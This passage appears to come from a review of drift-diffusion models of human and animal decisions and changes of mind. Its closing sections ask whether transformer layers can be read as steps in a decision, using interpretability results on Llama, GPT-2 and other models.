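In real data, people's errors often differ in speed from their correct answers even when nothing favours either side. Roger Ratcliff accounted for slow errors in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Trials with a low drift produce more errors and also take longer, so errors are slow on average. Random variation in the starting point makes errors fast instead. Fast errors alone therefore do not show a systematic head start. A researcher also needs to check whether the errors tend towards the answer that the opinion favoured.

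There is some evidence that the two parameters respond to different manipulations. In *What cognitive processes drive response biases*, people classified stimuli as low or high. When one category came up more often, the fitted starting point moved towards it. When the experimenters moved the cutoff between low and high, the evidence changed instead. This makes sense because a common category is a good guess before the stimulus appears, while a new cutoff changes which category each stimulus is evidence for.

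### When the drift changes during a decision

If the drift is constant and we ignore the bounds, the average total follows the straight line z + vt, which crosses zero at most once. The true answer can then lead on average and later lose only if it has a head start and the drift favours the false answer. If the start is neutral, a late override in the average path requires the drift to change direction.

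A single decision can also reverse by chance. Suppose the drift is −1 throughout, so it always favours the false answer, with s = 1, a = 1 and z = 0. About a quarter of the decisions that end at the false bound were at least halfway to the true bound at some point. In these cases, noise moved the evidence towards the true answer for a while, and no separate process overrode the truth.

Psychologists developed models with a changing drift largely to explain conflict tasks, in which people have to ignore part of what they see. In the Stroop task, they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker task, they respond to a central letter surrounded by distracting ones. In the Simon task, they press a left or right key depending on which letter appears, ignoring the side of the screen it appears on. People are slower and make more errors when the irrelevant feature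 matches the wrong response.

Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published the diffusion model for conflict tasks in 2015. As Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, explain, it adds up the output of two processes. A controlled process handles the relevant feature and has a constant drift. An automatic process handles the irrelevant one, and its contribution rises to a peak and then fades. In its original form, the total is

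X(t) = vt + A · (t/τ) · e^(1 − t/τ) + s W(t)

where s W(t) is the accumulated noise. The automatic contribution peaks at time τ with height A. A is positive if the irrelevant feature suggests the correct response and negative if it suggests the wrong one.

The timing of the peak explains why the effect of the irrelevant feature changes differently with response time across tasks. In the Simon task, the effect is largest among fast responses and shrinks or sometimes even reverses among slow ones. An early peak produces this pattern because the automatic contribution has almost gone by the time a slow decision ends. A later peak makes the effect grow as responses get slower, as it does in the flanker and Stroop tasks. This difference in timing is psychologically plausible, since a stimulus on the left may activate a left response directly, while a distracting letter first has to be converted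 into a response.

The wrong response does not have to take the lead in this model, although the model is often summarised as a fast automatic response that a slower controlled one overtakes. At the start of a conflicting trial, the automatic process pushes towards the wrong response at a rate of about 2.7 |A| / τ, and the wrong response leads on average only if this exceeds v, the rate of the controlled process. Janczyk and colleagues illustrate the model with v = 5, an amplitude of 0.15 and τ = 0.07 seconds, values inspired by Ulrich's estimates. The automatic rate is then 5.8 and the controlled rate is 5. On average, the wrong response leads for about 11 milliseconds and covers less than 1% of the distance to its bound. With twice the amplitude, it would lead for about 59 milliseconds and cover 16% of the distance. People can therefore show a clear conflict effect even when their average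 path contains almost no reversal.

The reversal in a conflict task is also the opposite of a late override, since the wrong response is favoured first and the right one later. The same equation could describe a late override if the early, fading contribution favoured the true answer and the steady one the false answer. But most of the evidence for the model comes from people recovering from a distraction, and it does not show that the reverse sequence occurs.

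Lee and Sewell (2023), in *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks*, object to how the automatic contribution fades. Its drift has to change sign after the peak for the contribution to return to zero, so a distractor that first counted as evidence for the wrong response later counts as evidence against it. They consider this more than simple suppression, and propose a version in which the distractor's influence can weaken but cannot change sign. The earlier evidence then stays in the total, and the controlled process has to outweigh it. Similarly, later layers of a language model can either subtract an answer's support from the residual stream or outweigh it.

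Other models fit the flanker task using different processes. Attention gradually narrows onto the central letter in the shrinking spotlight model, but switches abruptly in the dual-stage two-phase model. A good fit to response times therefore does not establish which process produced them.

Liu and colleagues show that replacing a changing drift with its average over the trial, which lets researchers use the standard formulas, can give the wrong answer however much data they collect. In their simplest example, the evidence has a constant drift until a known time and none afterwards, and the decision has a single bound. As the number of trials grows, the drift estimated from averages always converges to a value that is too high. One reason is that the average depends on when the decision ended, which the model is supposed to predict. Averaging also discards the order of the evidence, which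 matters because early evidence can end a decision before later evidence arrives.

### How other people's opinions affect human choices

Researchers have used the drift-diffusion model to test whether other people's opinions give one answer a head start or change how people take in the evidence. In *Social conformity is due to biased stimulus processing*, Germar, Albrecht and colleagues (2016) concluded that opinions change how people take in the evidence. They fitted the model to a perceptual task and attributed conformity to a biased uptake of information from the stimulus, along with more careful processing. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of biased processing even on trials where people did not conform. An earlier pair of experiments by Germar and others had also found altered uptake and no shift in the decision criteria.

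*Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* (Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren, 2018) found mainly a shift in the starting point of evidence accumulation. Its 69 participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, with the difficulty set so that each person was about 70% accurate. Two arrows on top of the dots appeared to show the choices of two other players in the room, but the researchers had made up those choices. Both arrows pointed in the correct direction in 40% of trials, both pointed in the wrong direction in 30%, and they pointed in opposite directions in the rest. On some trials, the researchers also gave participants a rule to side with the other players or to go against them, and following or breaking it could affect the other players' pay.

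Toelch and colleagues found that, without a rule, the arrows shifted the starting point towards the side they indicated, but found no evidence that the arrows changed the drift. A rule to side with the others increased this shift, and a rule to go against them reduced it. The second rule also lowered the drift, particularly when breaking it could cost the others money.

Toelch and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from how informative the other people's choices were. In Germar's studies, those choices were right no more often than chance, so anyone who followed them was responding to social pressure. Following a reliable source is a way of using information, and it makes sense to count a single piece of information once. For a source that is right 70% of the time, that means adding ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds.

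The explanation is plausible, but the arrows were not very reliable either. When the two arrows agreed, they were right in four cases out of seven (57%). Participants got no feedback and could not easily have found this out, so their beliefs about the other players' reliability may have mattered instead. The arrows would also have to come first to give a literal head start, but they appeared together with the dots, and Toelch and colleagues did not measure whether participants looked at the arrows or the dots first.

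*Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* (Tump, Wollny-Huttarsch and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by timing. Participants saw a square of orange and blue pixels for one second and had to judge which colour was more common. During a four-second pause after the square disappeared, they saw a previous participant's choice, either about 0.75 or about 3.25 seconds in. Seeing the choice earlier should increase its influence if it changes the drift, because it has longer to act, but the timing should not matter if it moves the total only once.

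The first experiment kept 74 of its 99 participants and excluded the rest for reasons such as reporting maximum confidence almost constantly. Accuracy was 69% when participants saw no opinion, 84% when they saw a correct one and 47% when they saw a wrong one. Early opinions had somewhat more influence than late ones. The best-fitting model included both an immediate shift of 2.41 units of evidence and a social drift of 0.18 units per second. The drift totalled about 0.56 units by the time people answered. In a second experiment with 203 participants, where early and late opinions stayed on the screen equally long, the shift was again about four times as large as the total drift.

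So most of the influence acted like a single update, which fits the reliability account, since the opinions in this study were right 70% of the time. However, Tump and colleagues fitted confidence ratings, given at a fixed moment, rather than response times. They also note that timing may have had an effect for another reason, because people may assume that a quick choice is more likely to be correct and so let an early opinion cause a larger one-off shift.

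A study of children is harder to reconcile with that account. Large, Pellicano and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*, asked children aged 6 to 14 which way a cylinder was rotating. Before each cylinder appeared, a video showed one child or adult saying "left" or "right", a design meant to minimise group pressure. Among the non-autistic children, only those aged 12 to 14 consistently followed the advice, and in their case it changed the drift. The researchers compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better:

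| Effect of advice in the model | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point only | 3,535 | 4,258 | 7,841 |
| Drift only | 6,131 | 6,928 | 4,291 |
| Both | 2,985 | 3,148 | 2,918 |

A model in which both the starting point and the drift could shift fitted best at every age. When only one could shift, the starting point gave the better fit for the younger children and the drift for the oldest group. The younger children's choices did not consistently move towards the advice, so it is unclear what their shifted starting points mean. But the oldest group's results suggest that one person's advice can change the drift even without a group to conform to.

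Later work has found drift effects that depend on who gives the opinion. *Social influence and social identity* (2024) found in preregistered analyses that people's own group influenced them more than an outside group did, because it biased their uptake of information more strongly.

Drift includes everything that moves the total steadily in one direction, so the fitted model alone cannot show that a change in drift is a change in perception, as Germar and colleagues and Large and colleagues interpret it. In the experiments by Tump and colleagues, the coloured square had disappeared before the opinion arrived, so the social drift cannot have come from looking at the square differently. It may have come from a biased memory of the square, or from giving the opinion more weight over time. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* reports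 a drift bias without social influence. When the experimenters made people more or less willing to report that a target was present, a model with a drift bias fitted better than one with a shifted starting point.

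## Decision commitment and changes of mind in people and animals

In the drift-diffusion model, a decision-maker commits to a choice when the evidence reaches a bound, and later evidence has no effect. But people sometimes reverse a choice after they have started to act on it, which the basic model does not allow. These changes of mind usually correct an error, unlike a late override in a language model, which replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

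### Commitment and how to test for it

An animal's neural activity can favour one choice before the animal has committed to it. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* describes a search for moments when a rat's neural activity switched from favouring one choice to favouring the other. A switch counted only if the activity stayed on each side for at least 50 milliseconds and the lead reached a minimum size. Such switches were common in the anterior dorsal striatum and rare in the frontal orienting fields, a part of the frontal cortex. But activity in the frontal orienting fields does reverse when the evidence changes direction during a trial, as Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) found in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields across model-predicted changes of mind*.

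Commitment also differs from confidence, a person's estimate of the probability that their choice is right. Someone facing a deadline may commit to an answer with little confidence in it. A change to the stimulus can also raise confidence without improving accuracy, as it did in an experiment from *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. The more the change raised a participant's confidence, the more it reduced how often that participant changed their mind.

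The start of a movement is not a reliable sign of commitment either, since a person can decide and then wait, or start moving and turn back. A better test is whether new evidence still matters. The experimenter varies the evidence at random from moment to moment, and then estimates from many trials how well the evidence at each moment predicts the choice:

ln( P(right) / P(left) ) = b + Σ w(t) · e(t)

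Here e(t) is the evidence for "right" at time t, w(t) is the weight it carries, and b is any constant preference. After commitment, w(t) should be close to zero. A very large lead could produce a similar result without commitment, because the remaining evidence would seldom be enough to overturn it, but w(t) should then be small but not zero.

### Inferring when a rat commits

This test requires knowing when commitment happened on each trial. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, estimated this from the activity of hundreds of neurons. Their rats kept their noses in a central port for 1.5 seconds while loudspeakers on the left and right played clicks at random times. Each sequence of clicks lasted 0.2 to 1 second, with about 40 clicks per second across both sides, in ratios from 39:1 to 26:14. A rat then earned water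 by turning to the side that had played more clicks. Because it had to wait before turning, it could commit well before it moved.

Probes in the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats recorded an average of 318 neurons each per session. Luo and colleagues summarised the activity of the neurons related to the choice as a point z that moves through a space of two dimensions:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

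The input u represents the clicks. F(z, 0) is how the activity moves when there is no click, which Luo and colleagues call the autonomous dynamics. The difference F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the extra movement a click causes. The random gaps between clicks make it possible to estimate the two separately. Luo and colleagues did this with a neural network that learned F from the recordings and click times, without assuming a drift-diffusion process.

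Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in activity. Later they had little effect, and the activity changed mainly under its own dynamics, in a direction largely at right angles to the earlier direction. This resembles what happens at the bound in the drift-diffusion model, so Luo and colleagues proposed that the transition marks commitment.

Luo and colleagues then built a simpler model to find the transition on single trials. The clicks feed a drift-diffusion process, and each neuron's firing rate depends on the accumulated total multiplied by a weight. When the total reaches a bound, every neuron switches to a second weight. Since all the neurons switch together, their combined activity can show quite precisely when the switch happened. The researchers counted a rat as committed once the probability that the total had reached a bound exceeded 0.8. This happened in about 35%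 of trials. In the others, the rat may not have committed before the clicks ended, or the recordings may have been too noisy to tell.

The estimated commitment times varied widely and sometimes came more than a second before the rat moved. To check them, Luo and colleagues took the 9,397 trials in which commitment came at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks started and at least 0.2 seconds before they stopped. Clicks before the estimated time influenced the choice, and the weight of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. As the model predicts, the rats were also less accurate on trials without a detected commitment, and commitment was easier to detect when the evidence was strong.

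The check is not completely independent of the model, because the estimate of the commitment time uses the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the neural activity. But clicks and choices alone give only a rough estimate, so most of the precision comes from the neural activity. That activity also largely stopped responding to the clicks, which a large lead would not explain by itself.

When Luo and colleagues instead aligned the trials to the start of the clicks, the abrupt drop disappeared and the weights changed smoothly. Suppose that clicks have full weight until commitment and none afterwards, and that commitment times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 second. The average weight at 0.6 seconds is then half its original value, even though the weight on each trial is either full or zero. Averaging layerwise curves over many questions could hide abrupt changes in the same way.

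### Commitment close to a movement

Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, studied commitment in two monkeys that could respond whenever they liked. Fifteen tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey had to guess which target would end up with more. After it chose, the remaining tokens jumped faster, so an early guess saved time but risked an error.

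Thura and colleagues recorded 736 neurons in the motor and prefrontal cortex and the globus pallidus, which lies deep in the brain. During deliberation, cortical activity stayed on a surface whose two dimensions corresponded to the evidence from the tokens and a growing urgency to respond. At about the time of commitment, the activity left this surface and followed a path to the chosen movement. Until then, one component of the activity tracked the evidence with a correlation of 0.92. Afterwards, it reflected only which target the monkey had chosen, regardless of how difficult the tokens had made the choice.

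This looks much like the transition in the rats, but Thura and colleagues used a figure from their earlier studies, 280 milliseconds before the movement, as the time of commitment rather than inferring it separately for each trial. The result is therefore consistent with a distinct committed state but does not show whether tokens that jumped after commitment still affected the choice.

The monkeys' behaviour also fits a model in which they commit when evidence multiplied by urgency reaches a threshold. If urgency doubles, half as much evidence is enough. An animal can then commit to an answer late in a trial with a lead that would have been too small earlier, so the size of a lead alone does not show whether an animal has committed.

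### Changes of mind

In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked three people to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and to move a handle to the target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but on some trials the hand set off towards one target and then turned towards the other. Most of these reversals corrected an error.

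The nervous system takes time to process what a person sees and to start a movement, so the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of the dots came too late to influence the first choice. Resulaj and colleagues proposed that the brain keeps adding up this remaining evidence after the first choice. The person changes direction if the total reaches a second bound, on the other side of zero, before a deadline, and otherwise sticks with the first choice.

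The random fluctuations in the dots support this account. Early fluctuations tended to favour the first choice. On trials with a change of mind, fluctuations just before the movement tended to favour the final choice. This pattern would be hard to explain if people had moved the wrong way by mistake or had reconsidered evidence they had already used. Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover some changes of mind, such as those that depend on retrieving something from memory.

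van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extended the experiment to four targets, so that each movement showed both the chosen direction and whether confidence was high or low. Their four participants changed one or both on between 2.0% and 8.8% of trials. Changes in confidence were more common than changes in direction. In the participant who changed most, 5.0% of trials had a change in confidence alone, 2.6% a change in direction alone and 1.3% a change in both.

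The same process could explain both drops in confidence and changes of mind. In the model that van den Berg and colleagues fitted, evidence continues to alter the log-odds that the first choice is correct. A moderate fall lowers confidence, and a larger one reverses the choice. All four participants reversed only when the evidence favoured the other side by somewhat more than a bare majority. Confidence therefore falls much more often than the choice reverses, and a person whose confidence has fallen may still favour the same answer.

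Van den Berg and colleagues say that reaching the first bound ends deliberation for the purpose of starting a movement, but not for every other purpose. The initial response is therefore a weaker kind of decision, which the person can still revise. Of the two cases, only Luo's experiment shows "commitment" in the strict sense, because evidence after the estimated commitment had no detectable effect on the final choice.

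### Why most changes correct errors

Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, explain why continued accumulation tends to correct errors. The evidence favours the true answer on average, so a person who has reached the bound for the false answer has usually been misled by noise. More evidence tends to move the total back towards the truth after an error, and further from zero after a correct choice.

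The effect is easy to calculate with a simplified version of the model. Suppose the drift is 1, the noise is 1, the bounds are at +1 and −1, and there is no head start, so that 88% of first choices are correct. The evidence then continues for another 0.5 units of time, and the final choice is whichever answer is ahead. The first row below keeps the drift at 1. The others change it after the first choice:

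| Drift after the first choice | Correct choices that reverse | Errors that reverse | Trials spoilt | Trials corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, towards the truth | 1.7% | 24% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 89% |
| 0, noise only | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 0.9% | 82% |
| −1, towards the false answer | 24% | 1.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 67% |

With the original drift, an error is about fourteen times as likely to reverse as a correct choice, but corrections are only twice as common as changes from correct to wrong because there are far fewer errors to correct. If the later processing adds only noise, more answers get worse than better, again because correct choices outnumber errors. A count of reversals from true to false is therefore weak evidence that anything is pushing towards the false answer. Comparing the proportions of true and false leads that reverse is more informative.

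In human data, changes of mind correct errors more often than they spoil correct answers. Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, asked four participants to judge which of two flickering grey squares was brighter, over a very large number of trials. Participants changed their answer on 23.91% of trials, correcting an error on 18.53% of all trials and spoiling a correct answer on 5.38%. This raised accuracy from 66.95% to 80.10%. They reversed about 56% of their errors but only 8% of their correct answers.

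Changes were so frequent partly because participants could use new evidence from the squares, which stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds after the first response. But changes also tended to correct errors in the experiments where the dots vanished. In van den Berg's study, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong for all but one participant, whose result was not statistically clear. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012) found that changes of mind improved accuracy with four options as well as with two.

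Unlike this ordinary continuation of a decision, a late override would require either later processing that favours the false answer, as in the last row of the table, or noise that overturns the true answer's lead. Human changes of mind show that a lead can reverse, but they do not make a systematic shift from true to false answers more likely.

Turner and colleagues also found that people were slightly less likely to change their minds, and slower when they did, if the first 13-millisecond frame of the display strongly supported their initial choice. In the model by Resulaj and colleagues, evidence before the first choice should have no such effect, because the total is always at the same bound when the choice occurs. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed that the first frame also temporarily biases the drift, so that two decisions with the same lead could differ in how easily they reverse.

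### Reversals without new evidence

Unused evidence does not explain every reversal. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) showed 11 people moving dots for 800 milliseconds and told them to respond with a computer mouse only after the dots had disappeared. Participants still changed their minds on about 3% of trials. They had waited for the dots to disappear in 82% of these cases, and most of those reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots had gone, when little unprocessed evidence should have remained.

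These changes mostly followed slow first responses, whereas earlier studies had linked changes of mind to fast ones. These changes were also less useful, since the final answers after a change were correct more often than chance only at motion strengths of 12.8% and 25.6%.

Atiya and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which two groups of neurons compete, one for each direction. A third group tracks uncertainty and excites both equally. This feedback contains no information about which direction is correct, but it can prolong the competition enough for the trailing group to win. The model shows how an answer could lose its lead without any new evidence against it.

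Separate evidence suggests that the brain has signals for detecting errors. *Changing our minds about changes of mind* (Fleming, 2016) discusses an experiment by Peter Murphy and colleagues in which people pressed a second button when they noticed a mistake. Electrical recordings showed that evidence kept accumulating after the response. They also showed a signal over the frontal cortex that appeared when people detected their errors and affected how the later evidence influenced them. Fleming suggests that late sensory evidence and internal error signals may both contribute to changes of mind.

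In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) recorded activity inside the brains of 24 patients with epilepsy while the patients judged moving dots. Activity resembling evidence accumulation was most closely related to decision time before the choice in the pre-supplementary motor area and after the choice in the insula. For 13 of the 15 patients in the modelling analysis, a model in which accumulation continued after the decision fitted better than one in which it stopped. Because the dots remained visible during the response, we cannot tell from these data whether the patients were using new evidence or reconsidering old evidence.

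### Hand movements when people lie

People told to lie are a closer parallel to late override, since they may think of the true answer before giving a false one. Duran, Dale and McNamara (2010), in *The action dynamics of overcoming the truth*, asked 26 students questions such as whether they had ever eaten pizza. The students answered by moving a Nintendo Wii Remote towards "yes" or "no" on a large screen. With the last word of each question, a circle turned green if they were to answer truthfully and red if they were to lie.

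False answers took longer, and their paths curved more towards the true answer. A false "yes" took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for a true "yes". One second into the response, the average position for a false "yes" was still about 6% of the way towards "no", while for a true "yes" it was already 31% of the way towards "yes". *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* describes a similar average path for people who lied about their identity, first moving towards the true answer and then turning towards the false one.

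The experiment by Duran and colleagues suggests that the true answer competed with the false one while the hand was moving. But the instructions made this competition likely, because people have to work out the truth before they can give its opposite. When a user states a mistaken opinion, however, the false answer is already in the prompt, and a language model could adopt it without ever favouring the true one.

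The average path also reveals little about how often people favoured the true answer first. If one person in five starts toward the true answer and then turns back, while the others go straight to the false one, the average path bends slightly. It could bend just as much if everyone took a slightly curved path and nobody reversed. Researchers have to look at individual paths to tell these cases apart. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* used mouse-tracking to test theories in which people first form a quick intuitive preference that deliberation may then override. Neither of its two studies found the reversals that the theories predicted.

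Dishonest answers can even follow unusually direct paths. *Facilitation in Dishonesty is Subject to Task Constraints* (Tabatabaeian, Dale and Duran, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people privately predicted coin flips and earned money by reporting that they had been correct. Those who claimed suspiciously many successes moved quickly and directly to "Correct", with no pull towards "Wrong". They could have decided to click "Correct" before the coin landed, in which case the true answer may never have competed with it.

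To prevent this, Tabatabaeian and colleagues replaced the two options with "Heads" and "Tails" in a new experiment with 81 participants, so that a cheat had to notice how the coin landed. The suspected cheats no longer took more direct paths than other people when they claimed a success. Their paths were longer when they admitted a wrong prediction, which suggests that the profitable false answer was now competing with the true one. Neither experiment could show which individual answers were lies.

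## Whether network depth can stand in for decision time

To describe a layerwise curve as a decision, with a drift, a head start and a moment of commitment, a researcher has to treat each layer as a step in time. Applied to a network in this way, the drift-diffusion model makes four assumptions:

- each layer adds to a running total;
- the additions are repeated noisy samples of the same evidence;
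- the process stops when the total reaches a bound;
- after commitment, later input no longer affects the choice.

A network's layers add to a running total, at least roughly. But a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, has no noise and no stopping rule, and different layers do different kinds of work. Researchers can intervene on the network to test whether later input stops mattering, and so far the results vary by task.

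### Layers add to the total but also erase from it

The residual stream is a sum, like the evidence total in the basic drift-diffusion model. In that model, however, the next piece of evidence does not depend on the current total, whereas a layer computes its update from the current stream. If one answer is already ahead, the next layer can strengthen or remove that lead.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths problems. An update strengthens the stream's existing contents if it points the same way and erases them if it points the opposite way. After the first few layers, most updates in the first half of the network erased existing contents. From around the middle, layers mostly strengthened them. So if an answer's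 lead grows through the second half, the layers may be amplifying an earlier result without adding new evidence.

The second half also made smaller changes relative to the size of the stream, except in the last few layers, where they grew again. So the generally small updates before those layers don't rule out a late reversal. But these measurements cover the whole vector, and the direction that separates two particular answers could behave differently.

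Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed, whereas skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it but still affected the model's prediction. The layers in the second half thus seem to make largely separate contributions to the answer, so they resemble an accumulator more than those in the first half do.

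### A forward pass contains no noise

Running the same prompt through the same model twice produces the same vectors at every layer, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance enters only after the last layer, if the model samples its next token from the output probabilities. A hundred runs of one prompt therefore give a single layerwise curve, whereas a person shown the same moving dots a hundred times can give different answers.

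In the drift-diffusion model, an answer can take the lead and lose it through noise alone. In a network, if the true answer leads at layer 16 and trails at layer 32, particular components caused the change and will cause it again on the same prompt. The early lead is therefore not a random fluctuation, though it may still be unimportant or an artefact of the readout.

Some papers do describe the path through the layers with an equation that includes noise. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, ran them through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and recorded the last position's vector after each layer. The vectors followed similar paths. From a vector at one layer, the researchers could predict its position at a later layer fairly well by applying the average rotation and stretching of the whole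 group. The errors were close to a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so they modelled them as a random term:

later vector = average transformation × earlier vector + random term

Sarfati and colleagues point out that the real paths are deterministic. The random term stands for everything their simple prediction leaves out, including the rest of the prompt, which is available to the layers but not to the prediction.

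Its statistics also differ from those of a random walk. In a random walk, a forecast one step ahead is much more accurate than one ten steps ahead. In GPT-2, the variance of the forecast error depended only on the layer being predicted, growing by about 20% with each layer. Predicting layer 20 from layer 19 was about as uncertain as predicting it from layer 10.

A researcher could instead treat differences between questions, or between wordings of one question, as the noise. This is a reasonable way to describe a set of curves, but the spread then reflects how much the prompts differ rather than how uncertain the model was on any one of them.

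The layers also do not sample the same evidence repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, early layers gather the options and later layers choose between them. Equal changes in the log-odds at layers 5 and 25 may therefore come from different operations.

A layer also doesn't represent the same amount of processing in every model. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. Comparisons between models should therefore use the fraction of the network completed rather than the number of layers.

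### Every token passes through the whole network

An ordinary transformer cannot stop early when one answer is far enough ahead. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model runs all 32 of its layers whether the question is easy or hard, like Wald's tester who fixes the number of coin flips in advance. A single forward pass therefore has no equivalent of a person's response time.

In accumulation models, weaker evidence takes longer to reach the bound. Csordás and colleagues looked for a similar effect by calculating the average depth of the layers that most influenced later computation. They used 20 problems at each difficulty level of a maths dataset, and 20 questions for each number of facts a model had to combine. The average depth did not increase with difficulty or the number of facts.

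The layer at which an answer becomes readable can still vary. Gupta and colleagues found that in answers of two or three tokens, the first token reached the top of the ranking much later in the network than the others. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already produced the start of the answer. These results are compatible, because a model can carry out the same sequence of operations on every question while the correct answer takes the lead earlier on some than on others.

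### Testing whether later layers still use the prompt

A network could still commit to an answer without a stopping rule, since the rats studied by Luo and colleagues could commit well before they moved. The whole prompt is present from the start, but attention heads can read from it again at every layer. Researchers can therefore change the prompt's internal vectors partway through the layers and see whether the answer changes, much as one would test whether late clicks affected a rat's choice.

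In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested three 32-layer models with questions about 194 capital cities. For example, they ran "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" if they made the swap early enough, but still answered "Rome" if they made it in roughly the top third of the network. All three models had a clear transition between the two results.

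In other tests, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vectors at every earlier position with random ones. Accuracy on the capitals questions was unaffected when they did this in the top 30% of the layers. On single-digit arithmetic, a model specialised for maths kept its accuracy only when they did this in about the top 10%. When they switched off attention from a given layer onwards, arithmetic accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from. On questions about a paragraph of text, one of the three models needed the earlier positions until almost the last layer.

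Csordás and colleagues got a different result for arithmetic in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Replacing the vector at one position with an uninformative average had an effect only until about the middle of the network. Both the models and the tests differ. Removing a single number disturbs the computation less than removing the whole prompt, since other positions may already hold copies of that number.

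So there is often a depth after which the prompt no longer matters, but that depth varies by task. The swap shows when the last position has received the information it needs, but the model may settle on an answer later. For example, once the last position has received the information "Italy", it no longer depends on the original word, even if it has yet to retrieve "Rome".

This means that on a question as simple as a capital city, a reversal in the last third of the network would probably come from information already in the last position's residual stream, rather than from first-time attention to the user's opinion. However, the experiment used neutral questions, and attention to an opinion might happen at different layers.

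A closer test of commitment would be to push the last position's vector towards the other answer at each layer in turn. If the model had committed to an answer by layer 24, a push large enough to change the answer at layer 12 should fail at layer 24. The researcher would have to scale the push to the size of the residual stream, which grows with depth and makes a fixed push relatively weaker. A later push also has fewer layers left to amplify it, so a small decline in its effect would not be enough to show commitment.

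### Measures of reversal and settling

The order of layers might still indicate which questions people find difficult, even if layers are not moments in a decision. Hu and colleagues tested this with 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. The tests covered six domains: recalling capital cities, choosing the capital from two cities, classifying animals, completing sentences about people in various professions, judging logical arguments and recognising objects in distorted images.

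Many items had a tempting wrong answer. Chicago is the largest city in Illinois, for example, but the capital is Springfield. Other items had a weaker competitor, such as Marseilles instead of Paris. The researchers calculated two measures from the log-odds Δ(ℓ) of the correct answer at each layer ℓ. If L is the last layer and m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer, the change-of-mind measure is

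change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min(0, Δ(L)) − m

If the wrong answer's lead peaks at 2 and the correct answer wins, the measure equals 2. If the wrong answer wins, the measure is how much its lead had shrunk from its peak by the end.

The time to decision is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the end. If the model ends on the wrong answer, the value is L. (The printed formula takes the latest such layer, which would always be the last one, so the description in words must be what the authors intended.)

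Neither measure can detect a late override. The table applies both to three hypothetical runs of a 32-layer model, including the earlier examples of late override and pre-emption. The last column reverses the roles of the answers by subtracting the true answer's final lead from its largest lead at any layer.

| Run | Log-odds at layers 8, 16, 24, 32 | Change of mind | Time to decision | Reversed measure |
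|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer leads, true answer wins | 0, −2, −1, +3 | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Late override | 0, +2, +1, −3 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Pre-emption | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The measures mostly gave the expected results for their intended purpose. Both were higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, except that the change-of-mind measure did not follow this pattern for the professions and the logical arguments. Results were similar with the tuned lens, on the models that had one.

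How a model's preference changed across layers varied considerably with model size. When asked for a capital that had a tempting wrong alternative, the smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout its layers, while the largest Llama model favoured the right one throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city in the middle layers and the right one later. Across the domains, medium-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores. A reversal in one model is therefore weak evidence that a larger or smaller one computes its answer in the same way.

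Word frequency could explain part of the result for capitals. Early layers favour common tokens, and Chicago is probably more common than Springfield in the training text. In the comparison items, the correct answer can be the more common one, as with Paris and Marseilles. A preference for common words would then create an early lead for the wrong city only in the items where Hu and colleagues expected one. This objection applies less to the animal items, because "fish" is the wrong category for a whale but the right one for a salmon.

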